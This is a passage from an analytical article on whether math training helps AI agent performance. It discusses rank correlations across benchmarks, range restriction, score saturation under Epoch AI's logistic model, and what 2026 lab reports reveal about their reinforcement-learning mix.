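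A long span of release dates has a similar effect. Epoch's data on METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two models in the same order. Epoch warns that benchmarks covering a long period tend to have higher correlations for this reason.

Laboratories now also train on both kinds of task, so a 2026 model that is good at both may simply have practised both.

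### Why a low correlation doesn't rule it out

Looking only at the best models hides much of the relation between two skills. Six models in the table have both an Intelligence Index score and a Terminal-Bench-Science score, and the rank correlation between the two is 0.94. Among the top three, it is only 0.5. (Terminal-Bench-Science makes up 15% of the index, but removing it would not change the order of the six.)

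The general formula for this effect, assuming a straight-line relation with even scatter, is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where r is the correlation among all models, r′ is the correlation in the selected group, and u is the group's spread in math ability as a fraction of the full spread. If the correlation is 0.9 overall and the best models have a quarter of the full spread, their correlation is only about 0.46. With just a handful of models, it could easily come out at zero or below.

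Saturated tests add to the problem. Epoch's index predicts a model's score on a benchmark from its capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D and a slope α, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* sets out:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The score rises from 50% to 88% when α(C − D) rises from 0 to 2, but only from 95% to 99% when α(C − D) rises from 3 to 5, even though capability improves by the same amount. Epoch AI therefore warns that models are hard to tell apart when their scores are near 0% or 100%.

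On several popular tests, the top models now score close to the maximum or close to each other. OpenAI's table of results, as reproduced by the software company Vellum, gives GPT-6 Astra 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 87.8% each. On the index of coding agents, all three scored between 67.0 and 68.1. In October, the independent tester Vals AI had the top three models on Terminal-Bench 2.1 within two points of each other, at 86% to 88%. That test has only 89 tasks, so differences this small are very weak evidence of which model is better.

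Math training could improve agentic performance even if math and agent scores were negatively correlated across models, because developers have to divide limited budgets between the two. Suppose each unit of training on math or agent tasks adds one point to that skill and 0.3 points to the other. A model trained with eight units of math and two of agent tasks scores 8.6 in math and 4.4 as an agent. A model trained with the reverse split scores 4.4 in math and 8.6 as an agent. The correlation across these two models is negative, although math training improved both models' agent scores.

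### What laboratories disclose about the mix

To separate these explanations, it would help to know how much of a model's RL went into math, code and agent tasks, and how its scores changed after each part.

Of the 2026 reports, NVIDIA's two come closest to showing what math RL contributed, but neither can isolate its effect. The Nemotron 3 Super report names the RL environments but doesn't give scores for each stage. Nemotron-Cascade 2 is strong in contests but weaker as an agent. Its report gives the number of training examples for many tasks and some scores from before and after RL, but the model had no separate math RL stage.

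In its announcement, OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which could describe almost any mix of math, code and agent tasks. OpenAI updated Codex, its coding scaffold, at the same time to make computer use faster. According to Vellum, Astra can keep searchable notes in Codex during long tasks instead of repeatedly summarizing its history. Some of the improvement users see in Astra as an agent may therefore come from the scaffold rather than from training.
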